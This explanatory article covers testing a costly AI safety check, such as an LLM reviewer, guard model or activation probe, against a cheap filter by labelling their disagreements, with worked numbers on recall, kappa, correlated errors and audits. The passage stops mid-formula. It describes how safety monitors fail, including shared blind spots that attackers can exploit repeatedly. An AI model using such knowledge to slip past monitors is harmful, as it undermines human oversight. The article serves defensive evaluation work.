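# Testing a costlier AI safety mechanism where it disagrees with a simpler baseline

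## What is compared: a safety mechanism and a cheaper check

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use checks that examine users' requests or the system's answers and flag those that look harmful. Some checks cost almost nothing to run, while others use a second AI system as large as the first. Testing on disagreements can show whether a costlier check is worth using when a cheaper one is available. The tester collects the cases where the two checks disagree and works out which was right in each.

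Suppose a team runs a chatbot and already screens every request with a small filter, which takes a few milliseconds. The team then adds a reviewer, a large language model (the kind of program that also powers the chatbot) instructed to check each request against a written policy. The reviewer costs a few hundred times as much per request as the filter. After a trial on 100,000 requests, the team reports that the filter and the reviewer agreed on 97% of them.

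It is hard to decide from that number whether the reviewer is worth its price. It would have to catch harm that the filter lets through, or clear harmless requests that the filter blocks, often enough to justify the expense. On 97,000 requests the reviewer gave the same verdict as the filter, so anything it adds has to come from the other 3,000. The agreement rate (the share of all cases on which the two verdicts match) doesn't show which of the two was right in those cases. Published work uses such figures too. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), for instance, supports its choice of an AI grader partly by reporting that a second grader, from a different company, gave the same verdict on 95.2% of a sample of 250 answers.

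Below, the reviewer is the costlier mechanism, and the filter is the baseline, meaning the simpler or cheaper check that is already in place or could be used instead.

### From a case to a verdict

A case is whatever the mechanism evaluates: one request, one answer, a whole conversation, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. Most mechanisms give each case a score, a number that is higher the more harmful the case looks. The developer picks a threshold, and the mechanism's verdict is to flag every case that scores above it and pass the rest. What happens after the verdict is a separate decision. For example, the software might refuse the request, cut an answer off halfway, or send the case to a person.

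If a developer lowers a mechanism's threshold, the mechanism flags more harmful cases and more harmless ones. Two mechanisms can therefore disagree simply because one developer was more cautious than the other. Giving both the same numerical threshold does not help, because their scores are on different scales. A common remedy, which Karne (2026) adopts in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, is to run each mechanism on 10,000 harmless prompts and set its threshold so that it flags 1% of them.

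Some mechanisms give more than two verdicts. Qwen3Guard, a widely used open model for this job, labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. To compare it with a filter that only flags or passes text, an evaluator has to decide whether "controversial" counts as flagged or passed. That decision changes the disagreement set, which is the set of cases where the two verdicts differ.

### The kinds of mechanism

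The simplest check is a list of forbidden words. A slightly more complex one is a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort text into categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company builds traditional classifiers. People curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy, and the classifier learns the pattern in their labels. Because the classifier is never given the policy itself, it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

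A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or answers safe or unsafe. *GLiGuard* (2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates two tasks for such a model, judging whether a request is unsafe and judging whether an answer is unsafe given the request. Some newer guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of their input and reason in writing before giving a verdict. Developers can revise the policy without retraining the model, but the written reasoning takes time and computing power.

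Activation probes work on different material. As a language model processes text, it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers for each token, layer after layer. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input instead of the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the standard recipe, which they used at Google DeepMind. They run labelled examples through the model, save the activations from one layer near the middle, and fit the probe to predict the labels. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score for a text of *n* tokens is

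score = σ( *b* + (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ )

where *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j*, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe flags the text if the score exceeds the threshold.

That is very little arithmetic, and the monitored model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds little computation. But *Exstill* (2026), a chip designer's report, points out that a probe needs access to the model's internals and that developers must train a new one for each model. A company whose product uses another firm's model over the internet has no access to the activations.

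A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a written question about the case and needs no training for the task. In the prompt from *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which is typical, the judge receives a question and an answer and must reply YES if the answer is harmless or NO if it is harmful. It must also count incoherent answers and refusals as safe. Small instructions like this determine many verdicts. The judge usually returns a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and a developer has to rewrite the prompt to make it stricter or more lenient.

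The reviewer in the opening example is a judge whose verdicts are being tested. Researchers also use judges as adjudicators, to decide which of two other mechanisms was right.

The difference in cost between these mechanisms is large. Kramár and colleagues note that checking all traffic with a second language model of similar capability could double the cost of the service. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of these safeguards required 23.7% more computing. OpenAI used as much as 16% of all computing for safety reasoning in some launches. More recently, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use its GPT-6 Astra model to operate tools, "with significant compute cost". A check that must finish before the user sees an answer also makes the user wait, and flagged cases may take up staff time.

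The same device can be the baseline in one comparison and the costlier mechanism in another. A probe is the costlier mechanism when the alternative is a word list. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead uses probes as a cheaper first check that selects interactions for costlier analysis.

### Four outcomes of a verdict

Suppose for now that we know whether each case is harmful. The mechanism's verdict is then a true positive if it flags a harmful case, a false negative (or miss) if it passes a harmful case, a true negative if it passes a harmless case, and a false positive (or false alarm) if it flags a harmless case.

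Two rates summarise these outcomes. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the mechanism flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and usually report "specificity", which is one minus the false positive rate.

Suppose 1,000 of the team's 100,000 requests are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. (These numbers, like the others in the example, are invented.) The filter flags 700 of the harmful requests, so its recall is 70%. It also flags 1,980 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2%. Even at that low rate, nearly three quarters of the filter's 2,680 flags are false alarms, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

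Neither rate means much alone. For example, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tester can get almost any sensitivity from a medical test by moving its threshold, but the specificity may then be unacceptable.

### Two mechanisms on the same cases

In this example, the reviewer flags 800 of the harmful requests and 1,680 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 1.7%, both better than the filter's. But these totals do not show how much the two overlap. The reviewer's 800 catches might include all 700 of the filter's, or as few as 500.

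To find out, the team has to run both mechanisms on the same requests and check both against the same truth. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, set the same requirement for comparisons of medical tests. Each request then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table:

| | Filter right | Filter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 96,420 | 1,700 |
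| **Reviewer wrong** | 1,300 | 580 |

The 97% agreement rate includes 96,420 requests that both mechanisms judged correctly and 580 that both got wrong. The other 3,000 requests make up the disagreement set. A disagreement is a win if the reviewer is right and a loss if the baseline is right. The reviewer has 1,700 wins and 1,300 losses.

A win can be either of two quite different things, though: a harmful request that only the reviewer flagged, or a harmless one that only the filter flagged. Few teams would value these equally. Statisticians who work on paired medical tests, as in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, accordingly keep one set of four cells for people who have the disease and another for people who do not. The same split for the team's requests looks like this:

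| | Both flag | Only reviewer flags | Only filter flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (1,000)** | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| **Harmless (99,000)** | 480 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 95,820 |

In practice, the team starts with only the column totals. It knows that the reviewer alone flagged 1,400 requests and the filter alone flagged 1,600. To divide those totals between the two rows, somebody has to determine which requests were harmful.

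### Replacing the baseline or adding to it

Which of these cells matter depends on how the team plans to use the reviewer. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles for a new medical test. The new test can replace the existing test, come before it to decide who needs the existing test (triage), or be an add-on to it. A team with a new reviewer most often has to choose between replacement and add-on.

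In a replacement, the team switches the filter off, so every disagreement changes what happens to a request. The team now catches the 200 harmful requests that only the reviewer flagged and misses the 100 that only the filter flagged. It also stops blocking 1,500 harmless requests and starts blocking 1,200 others. The reviewer's gains must exceed its losses by enough to justify its extra cost. For medicine, Korevaar and colleagues write that an expensive test that replaces an inexpensive one should be substantially more accurate.

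In an add-on, the team runs the reviewer alongside the filter and acts when either one flags a request. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this the OR rule, or "believe the positive". The reviewer can change the outcome only for requests that the filter let through. The filter still catches the 100 harmful requests that the reviewer missed, so those losses do no damage. It also still blocks the 1,500 harmless requests that the reviewer would have let through, so those wins bring no benefit. That leaves the column of 1,400 requests that only the reviewer flagged, which adds 200 catches and 1,200 false alarms.

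An add-on of this kind can never lower recall or the false positive rate. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the sum of the two separate false positive rates as the upper limit on the combined rate. For the team, that limit is 3.7% and the actual rate is 3.2%. A report that an add-on "improved recall" is therefore nearly uninformative unless it also gives the number of new false alarms.

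The team could send the reviewer only the requests that the filter passed and get the same verdicts as if it ran both on everything. This would reduce the reviewer's work only slightly, because the filter passes 97,320 of the 100,000 requests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the medical version, in which every negative result triggers a second test.

Many deployed systems do the reverse, in large part because of cost. Anthropic screens all traffic with a cheap probe and sends only what the probe flags to a stronger classifier. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what its reasoning model reviews in areas such as biology. If the team copied this arrangement with its present filter, the reviewer would read only the 2,680 requests the filter flags, and the system would block a request only if both flagged it. Fanshawe and colleagues call this the AND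 rule. Under this rule, the reviewer can only clear requests that the filter has flagged. It would clear 1,500 harmless requests, but also 100 harmful ones that the filter alone would have stopped.

| Arrangement | Disagreements that change the result | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | none | 70% | 2.0% |
| Reviewer replaces filter | all 3,000 | 80% | 1.7% |
| Add-on: either flag is enough | 1,400 that only the reviewer flags | 90% | 3.2% |
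| Recheck: both must flag | 1,600 that only the filter flags | 60% | 0.5% |

Recall in the last row is low partly because the filter's threshold was left unchanged. Anthropic points out that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage when a flag leads to a second look instead of a refusal. A team building such a system would lower the filter's threshold to catch more harm at the start, which would change both the baseline and the set of disagreements to examine. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes a request with a very low probe score, flags one with a very high score, and calls a language model only for the scores in between, where the model can change the outcome in either direction.

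The agreement rate is 97% whichever arrangement the team picks. The number of requests that both mechanisms get wrong is also the same in every row of the table where the reviewer is in use: 100 harmful requests get through and 480 harmless ones are blocked.

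## What an agreement rate shows and what it hides

A mechanism's accuracy is the share of cases it judges correctly. In the team's trial, the reviewer judged 98,120 of the 100,000 requests correctly: the 96,420 that both mechanisms got right plus its own 1,700 wins. The filter judged 97,720 correctly: the same 96,420 plus the 1,300 requests on which the reviewer lost. Subtract one total from the other and the 96,420 cancel, so only the disagreements are left. The same thing happens with any two mechanisms that judge the same cases:

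accuracy of costlier mechanism − accuracy of baseline = (wins − losses) / all cases

For the reviewer this comes to 400 / 100,000, or 0.4 percentage points.

The agreement rate limits how much accuracy can change, because two mechanisms can differ in accuracy only on the cases where they disagree. If they agree on 97% of cases, one can be at most three percentage points more accurate than the other. If they agree on 99.99%, the most accuracy can change is one case in 10,000, and a team might reasonably decide, without labelling anything, that so small a gain would not justify the cost. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether to expect a gain or a loss.

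The costlier mechanism also cannot have more wins than the baseline has errors, because every win is a case that the baseline got wrong.

### The same agreement rate with opposite results

A smaller trial might have 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. The baseline catches 120 of the harmful requests and raises 200 false alarms. With 80 misses and 200 false alarms, it is wrong on 280 requests, so its accuracy is 97.2%. The costlier mechanism alone flags 140 requests and the baseline alone flags 160, so they disagree on 300. Here are three ways the adjudication could turn out.

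| Wins | Losses | Change in accuracy | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 60 | +1.8 points | 200 of 200 | 100 | 97% |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 110 of 200 | 190 | 97% |
| 60 | 240 | −1.8 points | 20 of 200 | 280 | 97% |

The team cannot tell these three outcomes apart until someone labels the requests, because in each one the costlier mechanism flags 300 requests, the baseline flags 320, and both flag the same 160. The mechanism with 240 wins catches every harmful request, while the one with 60 wins catches a sixth of what the baseline catches.

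The example also shows that the ceiling on accuracy gives a team little protection when harm is rare. An agreement rate of 97% leaves 300 disagreements in 10,000 requests, which is more than the number of harmful requests, so it is compatible with any recall from 0% to 100%. The change in recall can be no larger than the number of disagreements divided by the number of harmful requests. To be sure that recall had changed by no more than five percentage points, the team would need to see at most ten disagreements in 10,000 requests, an agreement rate of 99.9%.

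Now suppose that the costlier mechanism is broken and never flags anything, so it catches no harmful requests. It still agrees with the baseline on the 96.8% of requests that the baseline passes, nearly the same rate as the working mechanisms. Its accuracy is 98.0%, 0.8 points higher than the baseline's, because it avoids the baseline's 200 false alarms and misses only 120 harmful requests that the baseline catches.

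Accuracy doesn't show this because it weights misses and false alarms equally, so the team should apply the identity separately to harmful and harmless cases. Among the 200 harmful requests, the broken mechanism has no wins and 120 losses, so its recall is 60 points lower than the baseline's. Among the 9,800 harmless requests, it has 200 wins and no losses, which lowers the false positive rate by about two points, but few teams would accept so much lost recall in exchange.

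### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers who know that raw agreement can mislead often report Cohen's kappa instead. Two mechanisms that both pass nearly everything will agree on most cases even if they place their few flags at random, and kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = ( *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ ) / ( 1 − *p*ₑ )

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate, and *p*ₑ is the agreement rate expected if each mechanism flagged the same share of cases but chose which cases to flag at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

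In the example, the baseline flags 3.2% of requests and the costlier mechanism flags 3.0%. By chance, they would both flag 0.032 × 0.030 of the requests and both pass 0.968 × 0.970 of them, which adds up to 94%. Chance therefore accounts for most of the 97% agreement. Kappa is (0.97 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94), or about 0.50. For the mechanism that never flags, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 96.8%, so kappa is 0. Kappa therefore improves on the agreement rate, which made this broken mechanism look fine.

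However, kappa is 0.50 in all three rows of the table. The formula uses only the two mechanisms' verdicts, and not whether those verdicts are correct. It is also symmetrical, so swapping the mechanisms would turn every win into a loss without changing kappa.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) illustrates both points on real data. Young took 10,276 cases in which a language model had changed its answer to match a misleading hint, and compared two methods of checking whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The cheaper method used a list of 38 text patterns, with a panel of three language models for cases the patterns missed. The costlier method used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and cost $48.99 for the whole set. The two methods agreed on 73.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.28.

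For hints that the paper labels "unethical", the two methods agreed on 82.3% of cases, slightly more than for "grader" hints (80.8%). But kappa was lower, 0.35 against 0.42, because both methods classified more of the unethical-hint cases as "acknowledged", which raised the agreement expected by chance. The pattern was most extreme for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, where the simpler method alone found an acknowledgement in 883 cases and the judge alone in 2.

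The 883-to-2 split shows that the judge applied a stricter standard than the text patterns, but not which method was more accurate. The text patterns accepted any mention of the hint, while the judge required evidence that the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Young considers both standards defensible and had no human labels to choose between them. The judge could be right in nearly all of the 885 disagreements or wrong in nearly all of them, depending on which standard the user needs.

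### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Agreement can sometimes reveal who is accurate, and statisticians have used this for decades. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records in which several observers answer the same question and nobody knows the true answer. The method estimates the true answers from the observers' responses, uses those estimates to calculate how often each observer errs, uses the error rates to improve the estimates, and repeats until the numbers settle. The standard form of the model assumes that, for a given true answer, one observer's mistake does not make another's more likely.

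The role of that assumption is easiest to see in an equation from Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Two mechanisms that only flag or pass will agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *e*₁₂ is the share of cases on which both err, then

agreement = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂

High agreement can therefore come from few errors or from many shared ones. The equation has three unknowns, so a single agreement rate cannot determine them. But if errors are independent, *e*₁₂ is just *e*₁ × *e*₂, and one unknown disappears. With a third mechanism there are three agreement rates and three unknown error rates, and the equations have an exact solution:

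(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

where *a*₁₂ is the agreement rate between mechanisms 1 and 2, and so on. Say that three filters agree pairwise on 86%, 81.5% and 78% of cases. The formula gives error rates of 5%, 10% and 15% without a single label. It also needs all three to be better than chance, since three filters that were wrong 95%, 90% and 85% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often.

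Platanios and colleagues tried this on classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "beverage". Each classifier had been given a different kind of evidence to make their errors independent. The exact solution still produced some impossible error rates, and its estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Joint error rates differed from those predicted under independence by about eight times the prediction itself. When Platanios and colleagues dropped the independence assumption and searched for the least dependent set of error rates that fitted the observed agreement, the average error fell to 0.5 points. On a second dataset, of brain scans, the same method was off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4 points with eight. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) later accepted the general agreement equations but criticised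 the solution for independent classifiers as logically inconsistent, because its formula can return an irrational number when every error rate on a finite sample must be a ratio of whole numbers.

A team that assumes its baseline and its costlier mechanism err independently will underestimate the costlier mechanism's error rate whenever the errors overlap more than independence implies. Suppose the team in the 10,000-request example knows that its baseline errs on 2.8% of requests, sees 97% agreement, and assumes independent errors. The equation then gives the costlier mechanism an error rate of 0.2%, or about 21 requests. In the three outcomes in the table, it actually made 100, 280 and 460 errors.

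#### How far real errors overlap

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured how often the two components of a system that rates the severity of network alarms were wrong on the same records. One component is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other looks up the five most similar past alarms. Both assign one of four severity levels, and when they disagree the system adopts the more severe rating. On 82,332 test records, the components were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, about 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

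The dangerous error in this setting is rating an alarm as less severe than it is. The system made 1,793 such errors, and its two components had agreed in 1,625 of them (90.6%). A human analyst who reviewed only disagreements would not have seen those 1,625.

McDonnell and colleagues, however, calculated the 90.6% after the more-severe-rating rule had already removed 92.8% of the under-ratings that fell on disagreements. If the system instead averages the two components' probabilities, it makes about 3,950 under-ratings, and the same 1,625 are roughly 41% of the total. Shared errors therefore made up most of the dangerous errors only after the rule, which cannot correct them, had removed most of the others.

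The figure of 3.5 does not prove that the components share a flaw either. McDonnell and colleagues compared overall error rates, and some true severity levels may simply be harder for every component. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful, and two filters each miss 40% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones, with errors that are independent once the truth is fixed. Both filters will be wrong on about 36 requests in 10,000. Multiplying their overall error rates predicts fewer than 8, so the ratio is 4.7 even though the only common cause is that harmful requests are harder to classify. This matters to a team that relies on the second filter to catch what the first one missed, because when errors are independent given the truth, the second filter still catches 60% of the harmful requests that the first one missed.

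The overlap also varies. On a second dataset, hospital readmissions, the ratio was only 1.3. When McDonnell and colleagues made the random forest in the alarm system larger, the forest's accuracy rose by half a point and the components disagreed on fewer records (13.8%, down from 15.3%). Because fewer disagreements triggered the protective rule, the system's under-ratings rose from 1.83% to 2.18%.

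Neither component in that system is a language model, and both learned from the same records with the same 30 input features, so one would expect much overlap. But language models' errors overlap too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three models from different companies forecast 568 events and found that their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more similar with capability even after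 correcting for accuracy. If that trend holds, agreement rates between AI safety mechanisms will rise partly because the mechanisms share more mistakes.

### Judges that agree with each other and not with people

Several experiments from 2026 compared agreement among language-model judges with agreement between those judges and people. None tested a safety mechanism against a baseline, but they show how much the two kinds of agreement can differ.

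Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to raise agreement. They had five judges from three companies score texts under a written rubric, found the clauses on which the judges differed most, and told Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, to rewrite those clauses more clearly. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from the rest. They recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before the evaluation, which took 129,770 judge requests.

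On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges, as intended, from 0.577 to 0.646 on a kappa-like scale for more than two raters. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect. But the judges came no closer to the human experts who had rated the same summaries. Their correlation with the experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. Han and Kim suggest a plausible reason. A model that rewrites an ambiguous clause without seeing any human ratings has to choose one reading, and that reading may be natural for the judges but not what the experts had in mind.

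This result comes from one dataset. On two others, medical conversations and general chat, agreement among the judges did not rise by the amount Han and Kim had set in advance, so they could not examine the effect of such a gain there. The interval also allows for a small improvement. Still, a team that tracked only the agreement figure would have concluded that its rubric had improved.

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic label 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. Each model had to name the reason for a student's mistake, such as a slip in calculation or a gap in understanding, or answer that the transcript did not contain enough information. The models agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs) than with the human reference labels (0.524 to 0.597). The majority vote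 of the three models had a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels, no better than the best single model.

Part of that gap could come from the human labels, since the two people who labelled the excerpts had a kappa of only 0.588 before they discussed their 29 disagreements. But random human error would not explain why all three models erred towards diagnosing a gap in understanding. The people judged 21 excerpts undiagnosable, while each model gave that answer for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the recording cut out before the student finished answering, and every model still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

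The type of question probably matters a great deal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer. Questions about harm can be checkable, such as "Does this answer contain working malware?", or mostly subjective, such as "Is this advice manipulative?"

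### Failures that both mechanisms share

Han and Kim found a small example of a shared failure while preparing their experiment. One criterion for medical conversations passes a response only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. They tested it on a response that contained only follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judges from different companies, both passed the response, Haiku after correctly explaining that it should fail. If one of these judges had been the baseline and the other the costlier mechanism, this shared error would have counted as agreement.

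The main limit of testing on disagreements is that when two mechanisms can only flag or pass, a case that both get wrong never enters the disagreement set, however carefully the team labels that set. With more than two possible ratings, a few such cases get in. In the alarm system, the two components gave different wrong ratings on some 1,300 records. The chatbot can share the mechanisms' blind spots too. Karne found that safety monitors mostly caught requests that the model would have refused without them.

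Shared failures cancel out of the accuracy identity just as shared successes do, so wins minus losses is still the right measure of the difference between the two mechanisms. But shared failures do distort any claim about how good either mechanism is. In the trial with 100,000 requests, the filter and the reviewer together caught 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the team labels only the requests that at least one of them flagged, it will count 900 harmful requests in all and report a recall of 89% for the reviewer and 78% for the filter, when the true figures are 80% and 70%. The ratio of the reviewer's catches to the filter's is still eight to seven, but the report leaves out the 100 harmful requests that both missed.

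To find out about such requests, the team has to label some cases on which the mechanisms agreed. It should draw these at random and treat the cases that both flagged separately from those that both passed. In the 10,000-request example, both mechanisms flagged only 160 requests, so the team can label them all. Both passed 9,540, and any harmful requests that both missed would be among these.

The number of these cases the team must check depends on how high a failure rate it needs to rule out. If a share *p* of the cases that both passed is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So if a random audit of *n* cases finds no failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse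 events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and apply it to samples larger than 30.

| Agreed passes checked, none harmful | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Harmful cases that could remain per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

An audit of 300 requests would take as much labelling as the entire disagreement set in the example. If it found no harmful requests, there could still be up to about 95 among the 9,540. The baseline missed only 80 harmful requests, so the audit could not rule out that the costlier mechanism missed all of them too. With 3,000 labels, the upper limit falls to about 10. If the true rate is one in 1,000, an audit of 300 will find no harmful requests about 74% of the time.

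Teams can find more shared failures per label if they look where failures are likely. McDonnell and colleagues did this with alarms that both components had rated as normal. Of 25,642 such records, 448 were dangerous under-ratings. They trained a small model to rank records by risk, using signals such as the random forest's confidence. Analysts who reviewed the riskiest 15% of all records would see 411 of the 448. This kind of search is good for collecting and repairing failures, but it does not support the 3/*n* bound, which requires a random sample. It also depends on the mechanisms being less confident when they are wrong, so shared errors made with full confidence end up at the bottom of the ranking. A team with enough labels could also label a random sample and keep the two samples separate.

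The bound also applies only to the traffic that was sampled. A blind spot that ordinary users hit once in 100,000 requests will almost certainly not turn up in an audit of 3,000, but an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

Finally, an audit for rare failures needs very accurate labels. If an adjudicator wrongly labels 1% of harmless requests as harmful, an audit of 3,000 will produce about 30 apparent failures even when there are no real ones, and the team has to recheck them all. Harmful requests wrongly labelled as harmless are harder to notice. If the adjudicator is another language model with the same blind spot as the two mechanisms, it will miss the harmful requests they missed, and the audit will find no failures.

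## Choosing the baseline and collecting the disagreements

A fair test compares the team's reviewer with the strongest cheap option available, and the team should spend as much effort on tuning that option as on the reviewer. The filter is the obvious baseline because it is already in place. But if the filter is poor, the reviewer can beat it and still not be worth its cost, since a better cheap check might have done as well.

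### Picking a strong baseline

Several candidates take so little work and compute that a team can try them all. A word-count classifier learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a text, which works well when harmful and harmless cases use different vocabulary. A single call to a prompted language model is the natural baseline for anything that makes several calls, such as a debate or a panel of judges. A team with access to the model's activations can train a linear probe. The protected model on its own is also a candidate, because it refuses many harmful requests without any extra check. The team should choose among these using labelled cases that are not part of the test.

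The results in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrate how much the baseline matters. The mechanism is a language model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, using a written policy and four labelled example images retrieved from a specially built collection. Without the policy or examples, the model missed 87.5% of 872 unsafe images. With the policy alone it missed 41.3%, and with both it missed 24.5%. The full mechanism therefore caught about 549 more unsafe images than the model alone, but about 403 of those were due to adding the policy to the prompt and only about 146 to the examples.

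Liu and colleagues report all three miss rates, so readers can do this subtraction. If they had reported only the first and the last, the machinery would have looked almost four times as useful as it was. On a second dataset, of real advertisements, the policy text lowered the miss rate by 56.6 percentage points, and the full machinery lowered it by 59.4.

A team can also weaken a baseline by accident through its choice of test cases. Liu and colleagues started with 1,796 images and kept the 918 that an older model had misclassified without a policy, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure how many of those errors their method could correct. But the older model would be useless as a baseline on those images, because it was wrong on every one and any disagreement with it would favor the new method. A filter is useless as a baseline for the same reason when a team builds its test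 from harmful requests that got past it.

The protected model's own refusals can greatly change the result. In the running example, 200 harmful requests were flagged only by the reviewer. If the chatbot would have refused 170 of them anyway, the reviewer prevents only 30 harmful answers. Karne argues that a monitor's value depends on the model it protects, and asks evaluators to report recall on the requests the model would answer, alongside the usual figures.

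### Matching the thresholds and freezing them

Suppose the team lowers the filter's threshold until it flags 4% of harmless requests instead of 2%, and its recall rises from 70% to 80%. On the same 100,000 requests, the stricter filter and the original disagree on 2,080, of which 100 are harmful and 1,980 harmless, so their agreement rate is 97.9%. The stricter filter is the same program with a different setting, yet it gained ten points of recall, as much as the reviewer did.

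In all 2,080 disagreements, the stricter copy flags the request and the other passes it. When the split is this lopsided, the mechanisms may differ mainly in strictness. The reviewer and the filter, by contrast, each flagged about 1,500 requests that the other passed.

Setting both thresholds to flag the same share of harmless cases removes this effect, but the sample of harmless cases must be fairly large. With 1,000 cases and a target of 1%, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. These cases should resemble the traffic in the test but not come from it. The team should freeze both thresholds before it looks at any disagreements, so that it can't keep adjusting them until some of the losses disappear.

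If the costlier mechanism is a judge with no threshold, it is easiest to measure its false positive rate, then move the baseline's threshold to match it. The judge's strictness still depends on its instructions, though. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language-model judges records of AI agents' actions, once with a strict policy and once with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Switching to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and nearly all the changes were from unsafe to safe. The researchers deliberately over-represented ambiguous records, so the share would probably be lower on ordinary ones. Even so, a team that changes the judge's policy wording after matching the false positive rates has to match them again.

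The systems in the image comparison also weren't matched for strictness. Judging by the precision that Liu and colleagues report (the share of flags that are correct), the bare model wrongly flagged about 11 of the 46 safe images, the model with the policy about 17, and the full machinery about 20. Some of the extra catches may therefore come from a greater readiness to flag. Forty-six images are too few to settle this, especially since another model had already misclassified all of them.

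### Measuring the mechanism's disagreement with itself

Language models can give different answers to identical input. Developers usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether that is enough. Under these settings, four model judges compared each pair of chatbot answers ten times. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all.

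A team can measure this for its own reviewer by running it twice. Say that the second run changes the verdict on 1,200 of the 100,000 requests. The filter's verdicts stay the same, so each change either takes a request out of the disagreement set or puts one in. Neither run is special, so on average the changes split evenly. About 600 of the original 3,000 disagreements disappear, and about 600 new ones replace them. In general,

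share of disagreements that disappear on a rerun ≈ *s* / (2*d*)

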